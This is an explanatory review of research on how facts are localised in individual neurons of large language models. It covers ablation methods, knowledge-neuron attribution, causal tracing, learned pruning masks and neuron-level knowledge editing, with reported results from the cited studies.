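# Knowledge localisation and redundant neurons in large language models

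## What is a neuron in a language model, and what does it mean to prune or mask one?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Researchers who study knowledge localisation try to find which parts of the network carry a particular fact, skill or behaviour. Those who study redundancy remove parts, or leave them out of training, and measure how little performance on a task drops. Both groups write mostly about "neurons" and "switching off" neurons, but neither term has one agreed meaning, so a result that holds under one meaning may not hold under another.

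### From token to prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model that Meta released in 2024 and that is often studied in this field). The vector then goes through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update and adds it to the vector. This running total is called the residual stream, and after the last layer the model converts it into probabilities for the next token. Inside a layer, attention first brings in information from earlier tokens. The neurons are in the feed-forward block, also called an MLP, which then processes each position on its own.

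Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, gives the classic form of that block:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\max(0,\;xW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2$$

Here x is the incoming vector. The matrix W₁ and the offsets b₁ turn it into a longer list of numbers, the function max(0, ·), known as ReLU, sets the negative ones to zero, and W₂ brings the list back to the width of the residual stream. Each number in the middle list is a hidden unit, and a neuron, without further qualification, means one of these. Its value on a given token is its activation. Multiplying out the second matrix turns the block into a sum over neurons:

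$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\sum_i a_i\,v_i+b_2,\qquad a_i=\max(0,\;k_i\cdot x+b_{1,i})$$

The vector kᵢ holds the weights that neuron i applies to its input, and vᵢ holds the weights through which it affects the output. After training, vᵢ is the same for every text, so the neuron can only vary how much of vᵢ it adds to the residual stream.

Most recent models use a gated version of the block. Shazeer tested several and *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted the one called SwiGLU:

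$$\mathrm{FFN}_{\mathrm{SwiGLU}}(x)=\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(xW_{\mathrm{gate}})\odot xW_{\mathrm{up}}\big)\,W_{\mathrm{down}}$$

The sign ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a smooth relative of ReLU. A single neuron now has two sets of input weights, gᵢ and uᵢ, and one output vector dᵢ:

$$a_i=\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i\cdot x)\,(u_i\cdot x),\qquad \text{contribution}=a_i\,d_i$$

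The output is still an activation times a fixed vector, but the activation can now be negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its vector. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang et al., 2024) describes a neuron that activates most positively on phrases such as "east coast" and most negatively on text about the Pacific Northwest. Gating also makes it less clear when a neuron is off, because a ReLU neuron's activation is exactly zero whenever its input is negative, while a gated neuron's is usually only close to zero.

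The 8B Llama 3 model has 32 layers with 14,336 hidden units each, or 458,752 neurons (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). The configuration printed in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) has no bias terms in the feed-forward blocks, so each neuron consists of 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 weights. Together, the neurons contain 5.6 billion weights, around 70 per cent of the model.

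### The key-value reading

The block, written as a sum, resembles a memory, and *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposes that it is one. In this reading, kᵢ is a key that matches some pattern in the text, and vᵢ is the value that a match retrieves. The researchers sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model and gave graduate students the 25 text openings that activated each neuron most. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Some patterns were shallow, such as openings that end in "substitutes", and others were about a topic, such as television shows.

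The evidence on values was weaker. Geva and colleagues compared the token each output vector promotes most with the token that followed the neuron's top example. The two almost never agreed in the lower ten layers. From layer 11 the rate of agreement climbed to 3.5 per cent, which is far above the 0.0004 per cent expected from chance but still a small minority of neurons. In at least 68 per cent of cases, no single neuron in a block favoured the same token as the whole block.

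This suggested that facts might sit in individual neurons, and much of the later search for them starts here. Geva and colleagues did not test that idea. A pattern like "ends in substitutes" is not a fact, and they did not switch off any neurons to see whether the model forgot something. The stronger claim spread anyway. In *DART-ing Through the Drift*, Tyagi, Cen and colleagues (2026) cite Geva and colleagues for a lookup table in which every entry encodes factual knowledge. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) more cautiously presents retrieval as one interpretation of the block. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) found neurons that do not fit this interpretation in OPT, an older family of open models with ReLU neurons. These neurons respond to a token's position in the text, whatever the text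 is about.

### What else goes by the name of neuron

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses "neuron" to mean the hidden unit, as do most people who try to interpret models. Researchers dispute whether this is the right unit to study, because a network may represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading them across overlapping groups of neurons (superposition). In work on fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task, "neuron" often means something else.

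*Let's Focus on Neuron* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) defines a neuron as one row of a weight matrix, that is, all the weights that produce one output number. *Neuron-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) refers to columns instead, but only because its matrices are transposed. In the gate and up matrices, each row belongs to one hidden unit and holds a third of that unit's weights. In the down matrix, each row produces one coordinate of the residual stream and contains one weight from every hidden unit in the layer. Changing one such row in Llama-3.1-8B therefore slightly changes all 14,336 of the layer's hidden units.

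*Not Everything is All You Need* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines a neuron as a single trainable weight. The feed-forward blocks of Llama-3.1-8B thus contain 458,752, 1,048,576 or 5.6 billion neurons, depending on the definition. The meaning of "ten per cent of the neurons" also depends on the definition. Removing a tenth of the hidden units leaves the other nine tenths untouched, whereas removing a tenth of the weights can take some from every hidden unit in the model.

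Some older work also uses "neuron" to mean a coordinate of a layer's output vector, which is a component of the residual stream rather than a hidden unit. *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) counts 13 × 768 = 9,984 such neurons in BERT-base, a Google model from 2018.

### Masking, pruning and training masks

To mask hidden units is to switch them off while the model runs. Tyagi and colleagues do this by multiplying the list of activations by a list M of ones and zeros before the down matrix:

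$$\hat z=(M\odot a)\,W_{\mathrm{down}}$$

Setting entry i of the mask to zero removes the term aᵢdᵢ from the sum. Nothing else in the model uses aᵢ, so the neuron's gate and up weights also stop affecting the output. Pruning the neuron permanently deletes all 12,288 of its weights, which makes the model smaller and gives exactly the same output as masking the neuron with zero. Many pruning methods, however, delete individual weights, which removes some of the weights from a great many neurons but may not remove any neuron entirely.

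A mask can stay fixed or change as the text goes on, and this affects what a large percentage of masked neurons means. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative feed-forward blocks. They chose which activations to switch off afresh on every forward pass, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. A neuron that is weak on one passage may be strong on the next, so this result does not mean that 92.2 per cent of the neurons could be deleted. Tyagi and colleagues encountered this problem when they computed a mask from the opening of a text and kept it, and the output became incoherent once the subject changed.

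A training mask is a different thing again. Chen and colleagues write it as a rule for each weight θⱼ at training step t, where N is the chosen set and ∇θⱼ is the gradient, the direction and size of change that would reduce the error:

$$\theta_j^{t+1}=\begin{cases}\mathrm{Optimizer}(\theta_j^{t},\nabla\theta_j^{t}) & \theta_j\in N\\ \theta_j^{t} & \theta_j\notin N\end{cases}$$

Xu and colleagues get the same effect by setting the gradients of the unchosen rows to zero. The frozen weights keep their old values and are still used in every computation, during and after training. If a model learns a task well with a tenth of its weights in N, that is evidence about where learning needs to happen, not about whether the model could run without the other nine tenths.

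### Zero or the average

Masking also requires choosing a value to replace the activation. Zero is the obvious choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. The common alternative is the neuron's mean activation over some reference texts. The neuron then adds the same vector on every token, so it no longer responds to the text, but later layers still receive roughly its usual contribution.

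Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output does harm. It deletes information about the input, which is the effect researchers want to measure. It can also insert misleading information, by making the rest of the model compute as if the input were different or by producing a combination of values that never arose in training. To isolate the effect of deletion, they searched for the constant that does the least damage. They tested attention heads and whole MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied OpenAI model, on a task that involves completing a sentence with the right person's name. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1 per cent as much damage as zero and 33.0 per cent as much as the mean, so most of the damage measured with zero or the mean came from the choice of replacement value.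 These proportions may not hold for a single neuron, which contributes far less than a whole block.

Replacing a unit's output with zero sometimes does less damage than replacing it with its mean. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found zero significantly less damaging in image-recognition networks. A plausible reason is that a unit that is silent on most inputs normally outputs zero and rarely outputs its mean. In transformers, zero replacement has mostly been the more damaging of the two. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a working submodel had to keep more components under zero replacement than under mean replacement. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places all such interventions on one scale, with the component's original signal at +1, no signal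 at 0 and the signal for the opposite answer at −1. The positions of zero and mean replacement on this scale varied from prompt to prompt, so the same procedure disturbs a model by different amounts on different texts.

### Redundant for what?

A neuron is redundant for a task if removing it, with all the others in place, leaves performance on that task almost unchanged. Performance may be the share of questions a model gets right. When the task is simply predicting text, the usual measure is perplexity:

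$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(t_n\mid t_1,\dots,t_{n-1})\Big)$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 5 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to pick among five equally likely tokens. In Shazeer's comparison, at equal size, the ReLU block reached a log-perplexity of 1.677 and the SwiGLU block 1.636, or perplexities of about 5.35 and 5.13. Because perplexity is an average over all the text, a model can lose a rarely used fact with almost no change in its perplexity.

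Neurons can be redundant for different reasons, one of which is that they are never active. Voita and colleagues found that in the largest OPT model they studied, with 66 billion parameters, more than 70 per cent of the neurons in some layers stayed at zero across over 20 million tokens of varied text. Removing these neurons changes nothing on that text, but Voita and colleagues acknowledge that such neurons may respond to patterns too rare to have appeared in it.

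Other neurons are active but irrelevant to the task being tested. A neuron that contributes to French verb endings may be useless for English arithmetic, so a researcher who tests only arithmetic will count it as redundant. Dalvi and colleagues call this task-specific redundancy. They distinguish it from general redundancy, in which parts of a model hold similar information whatever the task.

Duplicate neurons belong to the general kind, but removing one from a network can still change its output. Dalvi and colleagues grouped BERT's coordinates by how closely their values moved together, kept one from each group, and could drop 85 per cent with no loss of accuracy. However, they tested the remaining coordinates by training new classifiers on them, which could learn to weight them differently, and did not run BERT itself on the reduced set. In a running network, each duplicate adds its own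 contribution to the sum, and masking it removes that contribution. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026), which is not about language models, removes a duplicate safely by expressing its output as a multiple of the other neuron's output plus an offset, so that the remaining neuron carries both contributions.

The rest of the model may compensate when part of it is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that after one attention layer was removed, another had a larger effect on the output. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation across several models, though it was noisy and incomplete. Ahmad and colleagues doubt that the removal activates a new mechanism. In their experiments, many later units, including neurons, already opposed the signal in the intact model, and they opposed it less when the signal weakened.

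The other neurons can compensate for a removed one without changing, if there were enough of them to begin with. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, identified six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". They switched off nearly all the other neurons in the same six layers, then removed the six in every combination and measured how far the predictions moved by KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. With all six present, the divergence was 0.06. Removing any single one left it between 0.06 and 0.07, even for the neuron that preserved most of the behaviour when kept alone. Removing that neuron and one particular partner raised the divergence to 0.65, removing a third raised it to 2.20, and removing all six raised it to 4.56. Each of the six is therefore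 redundant when tested individually, but deleting them all on that basis would destroy the behaviour. But in another group, which copies a name from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

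## How do researchers look for the neurons behind a fact?

Shilov and colleagues could remove their six neurons in every combination because there are only 64. A whole model has far too many combinations to test, so researchers usually give every neuron an importance score for a fact, then switch off the highest scorers together to see whether the model still produces the fact. The choice of score matters because one that tests neurons one at a time would have missed all six of Shilov's.

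### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) proposed the best-known method in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They treated the feed-forward block as a key-value memory and supposed that a small set of "knowledge neurons" expresses each fact. They studied BERT-base, which fills in a blank in a sentence instead of continuing a text. It has 12 layers of 3,072 hidden units, or 36,864 neurons.

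A fact here means a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). The matching prompt is "The capital of Ireland is ___". Since a neuron might respond to the wording of a single prompt, the researchers used many paraphrases from ParaRel, a collection of templates written by experts. They dropped relations with fewer than four templates. The remaining 34 relations had 8.63 templates each on average, which produced 253,448 prompts about 27,738 facts.

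For each prompt, they gave every neuron an attribution score at the position of the blank:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(a_i)=\bar a_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial P(\alpha\,\bar a_i)}{\partial a_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here āᵢ is the neuron's activation when the model runs normally, and P is the probability of the correct answer as a function of that activation. The formula multiplies āᵢ by the average gradient of P as the activation rises from zero to āᵢ. The researchers approximated the integral with a sum over 20 steps.

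They first kept the neurons that scored more than 0.2 times the highest score for each prompt. They then kept only those that passed this threshold for a large enough share of the fact's prompts, initially 70 per cent. This second filter should remove neurons that respond to grammar or to a particular phrase, because they should pass for some paraphrases and fail for others. However, it cannot remove a neuron that promotes the word "Dublin" in any context, because the answer is the same in every paraphrase.

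This procedure left 4.13 neurons per fact on average. The number is small because the researchers adjusted the required share for each relation, five percentage points at a time, until the average was between two and five, so it is not a finding about BERT. They did find that most of these neurons were in the top layers. The two for (Ireland, capital, Dublin), for example, were in layers 9 and 10. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09.

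### Scaling one neuron or many

The score uses integrated gradients, a technique from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). In its original form it divides up credit among the inputs of a network F. One chooses a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line from there to the real input x:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

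The credits add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. According to *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), this property lets researchers interpret each credit as a contribution to the change. Other attribution methods, such as layer-wise relevance propagation, pass credit back through the network by different rules.

A network with two neurons shows why the path matters. Suppose its output is min(1, a + b), where a and b are the neurons' activations, and both are 1. Their sum is 2, which is above the maximum output of 1, so a small change in either activation has no effect. The plain gradient is therefore 0 for both neurons, even though removing both would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

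If both neurons rise from 0 together, the output is min(1, 2α) when each is at α. The output rises until α reaches one half and then stays flat. The gradient for each neuron is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each gets a credit of 0.5. The two credits add up to 1, which is the difference in output between having both neurons and having neither.

If a rises alone while b stays at 1, the output is min(1, α + 1), which is 1 all the way. The gradient is 0 throughout, so a gets no credit, and neither does b when its turn comes. This follows from basic calculus, since integrating a derivative gives the difference between the endpoints:

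$$\bar a_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial P(\alpha\,\bar a_i)}{\partial a_i}\,d\alpha=P(\bar a_i)-P(0)$$

When only one neuron's activation changes, its integrated gradient exactly equals the effect of masking the neuron by setting its activation to zero. The integral therefore gives no more information than a plain masking experiment and, like masking, it misses neurons that back each other up.

Dai and colleagues' equations describe this second version, in which one neuron is scaled and everything else stays fixed, but their running time suggests that the code did something else. They report 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts. Scaling 36,864 neurons one at a time, in 20 steps on nine prompts, would take 6.6 million gradient calculations, or about 500,000 per second, which is implausible on the V100 graphics processors they used. If all the neurons in a layer are scaled together, however,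 one calculation gives all their gradients. Scaling one whole layer at a time would take 2,160 calculations, or about 160 per second, which is realistic. The code very probably scaled many neurons together, so the published scores probably measure something different from what the published formula defines.

This probably made the method better at finding neurons that do the same job, because two such neurons in the same layer would split the credit, as a and b do when they rise together. But if the code did go layer by layer, a backup neuron in another layer would have stayed at its usual activation and could still hide a neuron's contribution. Scaling a layer also puts the model into states it never enters in normal use, such as one with every neuron in the layer at a quarter of its usual activation. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) proposes a different method, called conductance, which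 scales the network's input and lets the hidden neurons change as a result. It then measures how much of the change in the output passes through each neuron.

### Suppressing and amplifying

Dai and colleagues tested each fact's knowledge neurons by setting their activations to zero. This lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03 per cent on average, while doubling the activations raised it by 31.17 per cent. For comparison, they chose neurons by activation alone, with the same filters. Suppressing these neurons lowered the probability by 1.47 per cent, and amplifying them lowered it by 1.27 per cent. So the attribution score picks out neurons that matter more for the answer than the most active neurons do. But the 29 per cent fall is relative, so an answer with a probability of 0.80 would drop to about 0.57 and still be the model's first choice.

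The researchers also collected sentences from the web to see what activates the neurons. The average activation was 0.485 on sentences with both the subject and the object of the fact, with the object blanked out. It was 0.019 on sentences with the subject but not the object, and −0.018 on random text. The two Dublin neurons were most active on a sentence that called Dublin the capital and largest city of Ireland, and least active on one about enjoying a "Dublin experience" in Ireland. Both sentences name Dublin and Ireland, so in this example at least, the neurons responded to more than the two names.

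In a third test, the researchers edited facts by changing the output vectors of about four neurons. They subtracted the old answer's embedding (the vector that represents the word in the model) from each output vector and added eight times the embedding of a new answer. The model's answer changed in 48.5 per cent of cases, and in 34.4 per cent it became the intended new answer. The same edit on random neurons changed 4.7 per cent of answers and never produced the intended one. This was their only comparison with random neurons; the suppression and amplification tests used only the activation baseline.

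They also tried to erase whole relations by setting the output vectors of 20 neurons to zero. For places of birth, perplexity rose from 1,450 to 2,996, while for other relations it hardly moved, from 120.3 to 121.6. However, a starting perplexity of 1,450 means that the model already predicted birthplaces poorly. The result for places of work is more informative because perplexity started much lower, at 58, and rose to 140. In that test, perplexity on other relations also rose more, by 10.1 per cent.

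An open-source repository called *knowledge neurons* repeats the suppression and amplification experiments with similar results, except that suppression affects unrelated facts somewhat more than in the original. It also extends the method to GPT models, scoring neurons at the last position of the prompt. The method is still in use, and *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) compares it with other localisation methods. However, *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) disputes that such neurons hold knowledge at all.

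### Value neurons and query neurons

Integrated gradients take many calculations per prompt, which becomes expensive in larger models. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, developed a score that needs only one run of the model. Because the residual stream is a running sum, one can stop it at any point, convert it into word probabilities as if it were the final output, and read off the probability of the correct word w. A neuron's score is the amount by which its contribution raises the logarithm of that probability:

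$$\mathrm{Imp}_i=\log p(w\mid x+a_iv_i)-\log p(w\mid x)$$

Here x is the sum as the feed-forward block receives it, and aᵢvᵢ is the neuron's contribution to it.

Yu and Ananiadou use a vocabulary of four words to show why the score has to include x. The words start with raw scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which convert to probabilities of 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64. A neuron that adds 3, 1, 1 and 1 to these scores raises the first word's probability to 0.20. One that adds 6, 4, 4 and 4 has the same effect, because only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. Doubling the first neuron's activation, so that it adds 6, 2, 2 and 2, raises the first word's probability to 0.64. A neuron's effect therefore depends on its activation, on how much it adds to competing words, and on what the residual stream already contains.

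The logarithm matters because the plain probability of the answer rises mostly towards the end of the computation. With a score based on plain probability, the selected neurons were therefore only in layers 23 to 31 of Llama-7B, whereas with the logarithmic score they appeared from layer 17 onwards.

The researchers tested the scores on questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. They used only prompts for which the model ranked the right answer in its top ten. On 3,141 such prompts, switching off the ten highest-scoring feed-forward neurons reduced the average probability of the correct answer in Llama-7B from 21.5 to 9.2 per cent. Switching off the ten most active neurons raised it slightly, to 22.9 per cent. As with BERT, high activation was a poor guide to which neurons support an answer.

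Yu and Ananiadou call neurons that directly promote the answer "value neurons". They also looked for them in attention, dividing each attention head into small units that they call neurons too. For each prompt, they switched off the top 200 attention units and top 100 feed-forward neurons. The probability of the correct answer fell by 99.6 per cent in Llama-7B and by 99.2 per cent in GPT-2 large. Switching off 300 random units reduced it by 0.14 per cent.

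The researchers' totals for Llama-7B suggest that removing a small group of neurons can destroy an answer even when thousands of others support it. The model has 352,256 feed-forward neurons. For questions about languages, the positive scores among them added up to 77.4, but the total for all feed-forward neurons was only 2.5 because negative scores nearly cancelled out the positive ones. The top 100 neurons contributed 6.4, which was only about 8 per cent of the positive total but more than the net total.

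The score converts each neuron's contribution straight into word probabilities and ignores what later layers do with it, so it can miss an early neuron that matters only because it activates a later one. To find these "query neurons", the researchers started from a value neuron's key, which is the set of weights it applies to its input. The input is a sum of earlier contributions, so the inner product of the key with each earlier neuron's output vector shows how much that neuron helps to activate the value neuron. Switching off the top 1,000 query neurons in the shallower feed-forward layers reduced the probability of the correct answer by 95 per cent in both models, compared with 1.1 per cent for 1,000 random neurons.

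Value neurons mostly promoted words related to the answer. One in GPT-2 large, for example, promoted country names, including Chile, Nicaragua, Finland and Ireland. Most query neurons promoted no recognisable group of words, so a search for neurons whose output resembles the answer would miss them.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, approached the question from the other direction. They damaged the model's input and looked for the internal states that could repair the answer. Their method, causal tracing, has three steps:

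1. Run the model normally on a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is" and save the internal state at every layer and every token.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, "Ireland", so that the model no longer gives the right answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back one saved state at one layer and one token, and measure how far the probability of the right answer recovers.

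If restoring a state strongly recovers the answer, that state carries information about the subject that the rest of the computation can use. Feed-forward blocks had their strongest effect in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues concluded that the model retrieves facts about a subject at this point, and built ROME, an editing method that changes the down matrix in one of these layers.

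Causal tracing identifies a layer and a token position, not particular neurons. Yu and Ananiadou note that researchers usually apply the method to whole states because each state needs its own run. In Llama-2-7B, the matrix that ROME rewrites holds output weights for all 11,008 neurons in the layer.

Causal tracing and the method of Dai and colleagues examine different stages of the computation, which may explain why the first points to the middle layers and the second to the top layers. Dai and colleagues, and Yu and Ananiadou in their search for value neurons, looked at the position where the model gives its answer. Causal tracing also covers the earlier tokens, where the model processes the subject. A fact may depend on neurons at both stages, which would fit the query neurons in the shallower layers.

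### Learning which weights to remove

All these methods score units first and then test groups of them. In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) instead searched directly for a small set of weights whose removal makes a GPT-2 model lose certain facts and nothing else.

They froze the model and trained a mask over the weights in the upper half of its layers. Each weight has a mask score between zero and one. If the score is above 0.5, the weight belongs to the subnetwork, and the researchers remove it. A hard cut-off like this has no useful gradient, so they applied the cut-off when running the model but computed the updates from the underlying scores. Three kinds of loss guide the training. The suppression loss applies to the target facts:

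$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{suppress}}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U\,\|\,f(x,\tilde m\odot\theta)\big)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the mask m̃ keeps everything outside the subnetwork, and U gives every word in the vocabulary the same probability. The loss is lowest when the remaining model's prediction for the word after a prompt such as "A cafe is a" matches U.

A mask trained on this loss alone could succeed by ruining the whole model. The maintenance loss prevents that:

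$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{maintain}}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x,\theta)\,\|\,f(x,\tilde m\odot\theta)\big)$$

The second loss compares the remaining model with the intact one on other facts and on ordinary text from Wikipedia. A third loss penalises large subnetworks. The total is a weighted sum of the losses, so the result depends partly on the weights the researchers chose.

Each set of target facts had 11 to 40 statements on a theme, such as buildings or fruit. For the themes taken from WordNet, a database of word meanings, the method removed 1.4 per cent of the weights it could mask. Perplexity on the target facts rose by 590.9 on average, while it fell by 0.2 on other facts and rose by 0.5 on ordinary text. Removing the same number of weights at random raised perplexity on the target facts by 24.3.

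Bayazit and colleagues also trained masks that had to keep or remove all the weights attached to a neuron together. These masks removed 4.7 per cent and raised perplexity by 715.9 on the target facts and by 22.2 on other facts. Random neuron masks of the same size raised it by only 8.3 on other facts. This suggests that the neurons behind one set of facts also contribute to others, and that single weights separate the facts more cleanly.

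Because there are many weights to choose from and few target statements, training might produce a mask that spoils only those sentences. The researchers therefore tried to teach the damaged models to answer questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The models struggled with the questions that depended on the removed facts, which is better evidence that the method removed something more general than particular sentences. The training stops at one solution that works, so removing a different subnetwork might have the same effect.

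### Editing facts through neurons

The main practical use of these methods is knowledge editing, which aims to correct a fact in a model without retraining it. Two editing methods from 2025 work on selected neurons instead of whole layers.

*Precise Localization of Memories* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first, FiNE, because methods based on causal tracing tend to change too much about a subject. For example, after an edit to the next host city of the Olympic Games, a model may answer other questions about the Games with the new city. FiNE scores each neuron by multiplying its activation at the end of the prompt by the amount its output vector adds to the raw score of the old answer. Unlike Yu and Ananiadou's score, it ignores the rest of the residual stream. FiNE selects about 20 neurons per fact and leaves out the last few layers, because changes there make the model repeat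 itself. It then trains a small addition to each selected neuron's output vector so that the model gives the new answer, with penalties for repetition and for changes to its other predictions.

On a set of counterfactual edits to Llama-3-8B, FiNE succeeded in 100 per cent of cases and ROME in 99.4 per cent. Other facts about the same subject stayed unchanged in 90.5 per cent of tests after FiNE and in 41.9 per cent after ROME. The original knowledge-neuron edit succeeded in 17.1 per cent of cases, below the unedited model's 23.1 per cent.

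Pan and colleagues also tested whether it matters which neurons they edit. They kept the training step and replaced the selected neurons with random ones:

| Model | Neurons edited | Edit succeeds (%) | Edit holds when the subject has another name (%) | Other facts about the subject unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | selected | 99.8 | 90.6 | 84.2 |
| GPT-J-6B | random | 85.6 | 60.8 | 85.0 |
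| Llama-2-7B | selected | 99.9 | 89.8 | 92.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | random | 98.9 | 73.9 | 89.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | selected | 100.0 | 89.6 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | random | 100.0 | 79.0 | 84.1 |

In the two Llama models, random neurons did almost as well as the selected ones on the edit itself. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited neurons held the old fact, since training can write a new answer into unrelated neurons. The selected neurons did clearly better when the question used another name for the subject, which is the best evidence that the selection matters.

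Some of that advantage may come from the choice of layer. FiNE mostly selects neurons in the higher layers, whereas random neurons can come from any layer. When Pan and colleagues restricted FiNE to layer 5 of Llama-2-7B, it scored 73.7 per cent on alternative names, about the same as random neurons. Restricted to layer 20, it scored 87.3 per cent, close to the 89.8 per cent it scored without restriction. A comparison with random neurons from the same layers would show how much the choice of individual neurons adds.

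The second method, NMKE, introduced by Liu, Sun and colleagues in *Edit Less, Achieve More*, addresses the damage that builds up over thousands of edits. It scores neurons by the increase in log-probability, much as Yu and Ananiadou do, and selects two groups for each batch of prompts. "Knowledge-general" neurons have positive scores on many of the prompts, and "knowledge-specific" neurons have a high score on at least one. Each group is larger when many neurons have similar scores. NMKE then computes an update with an existing method, AlphaEdit, and applies it only to the selected neurons.

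The label "knowledge-general" is doubtful. When Liu and colleagues switched off the top ten such neurons in Llama-2-7B, accuracy on college biology questions fell from 37.5 to 4.17 per cent, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. The model produced brackets and corrupted symbols instead of answers, which suggests that it needs these neurons to write anything sensible.

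NMKE remained much more reliable than AlphaEdit over long sequences of edits. After ten edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a question-answering set, AlphaEdit succeeded in 99 per cent of cases and NMKE in 93 per cent. After 2,000 edits, NMKE succeeded in 94 per cent and AlphaEdit in 32 per cent. By 1,500 edits, AlphaEdit had also reduced the model's scores on mathematics and programming tests to zero. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to AlphaEdit's changes to unrelated neurons, which accumulate with each edit. But a mask also makes every update smaller, and smaller updates may do less damage whichever neurons they change. Only a comparison with a random mask of the same size could separate the two explanations.

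## Do the neurons found this way hold the fact?

The claim that a model stores a fact in a few neurons implies four things that researchers can test separately:

- Changing those neurons changes the answer, and changing random neurons does not.
- Other facts survive the change.
- Different wordings of the same question lead to the same neurons.
- No other part of the model can do the same work.

Dai and colleagues mostly tested whether changing these neurons changed the answer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) point out that such an experiment doesn't show whether changing another part of the network would have worked just as well.

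### Looking for neurons in a known place

Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, so nobody can check whether a localisation method has found it. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, got around this by putting new information in neurons they had chosen. They used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models' training text was older, so it could not have included these sentences. For each sentence, the researchers picked a small random share of a model's neurons and trained only those neurons' output vectors until the model had memorised the sentence. They then ran five localisation methods on each trained model and counted how many of the trained neurons each method ranked at the top.

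One method ranks neurons by the size of their contribution (activation times the length of the output vector). Another uses integrated gradients, as Dai and colleagues did. A third removes each neuron in turn and records how much worse the model predicts the sentence. The other two, Slimming and Hard Concrete, come from work on pruning. They learn a mask over all the neurons at once, keeping as few as possible while still letting the model predict the sentence. Hard Concrete also pushes each mask value towards zero or one.

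The table gives the results when the researchers trained 0.1 per cent of the neurons and each method could also pick 0.1 per cent:

| Method | GPT-2 small (% found) | GPT-2 XL (% found) | Pythia-2.8B (% found) | Pythia-6.9B (% found) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 56.4 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 46.4 |
| Slimming | 58.9 | 35.4 | 48.3 | 48.5 |
| Removing each neuron in turn | 54.1 | 14.3 | 16.5 | not run |
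| Integrated gradients | 53.5 | 13.8 | 18.0 | 29.3 |
| Size of contribution | 11.1 | 7.5 | 21.6 | 34.0 |
| Random choice | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

All five methods did far better than chance, which is good evidence that importance scores reflect where information is stored. But in the three larger models, integrated gradients missed more than two thirds of the neurons. The learned masks probably did better there because they test neurons together rather than one at a time.

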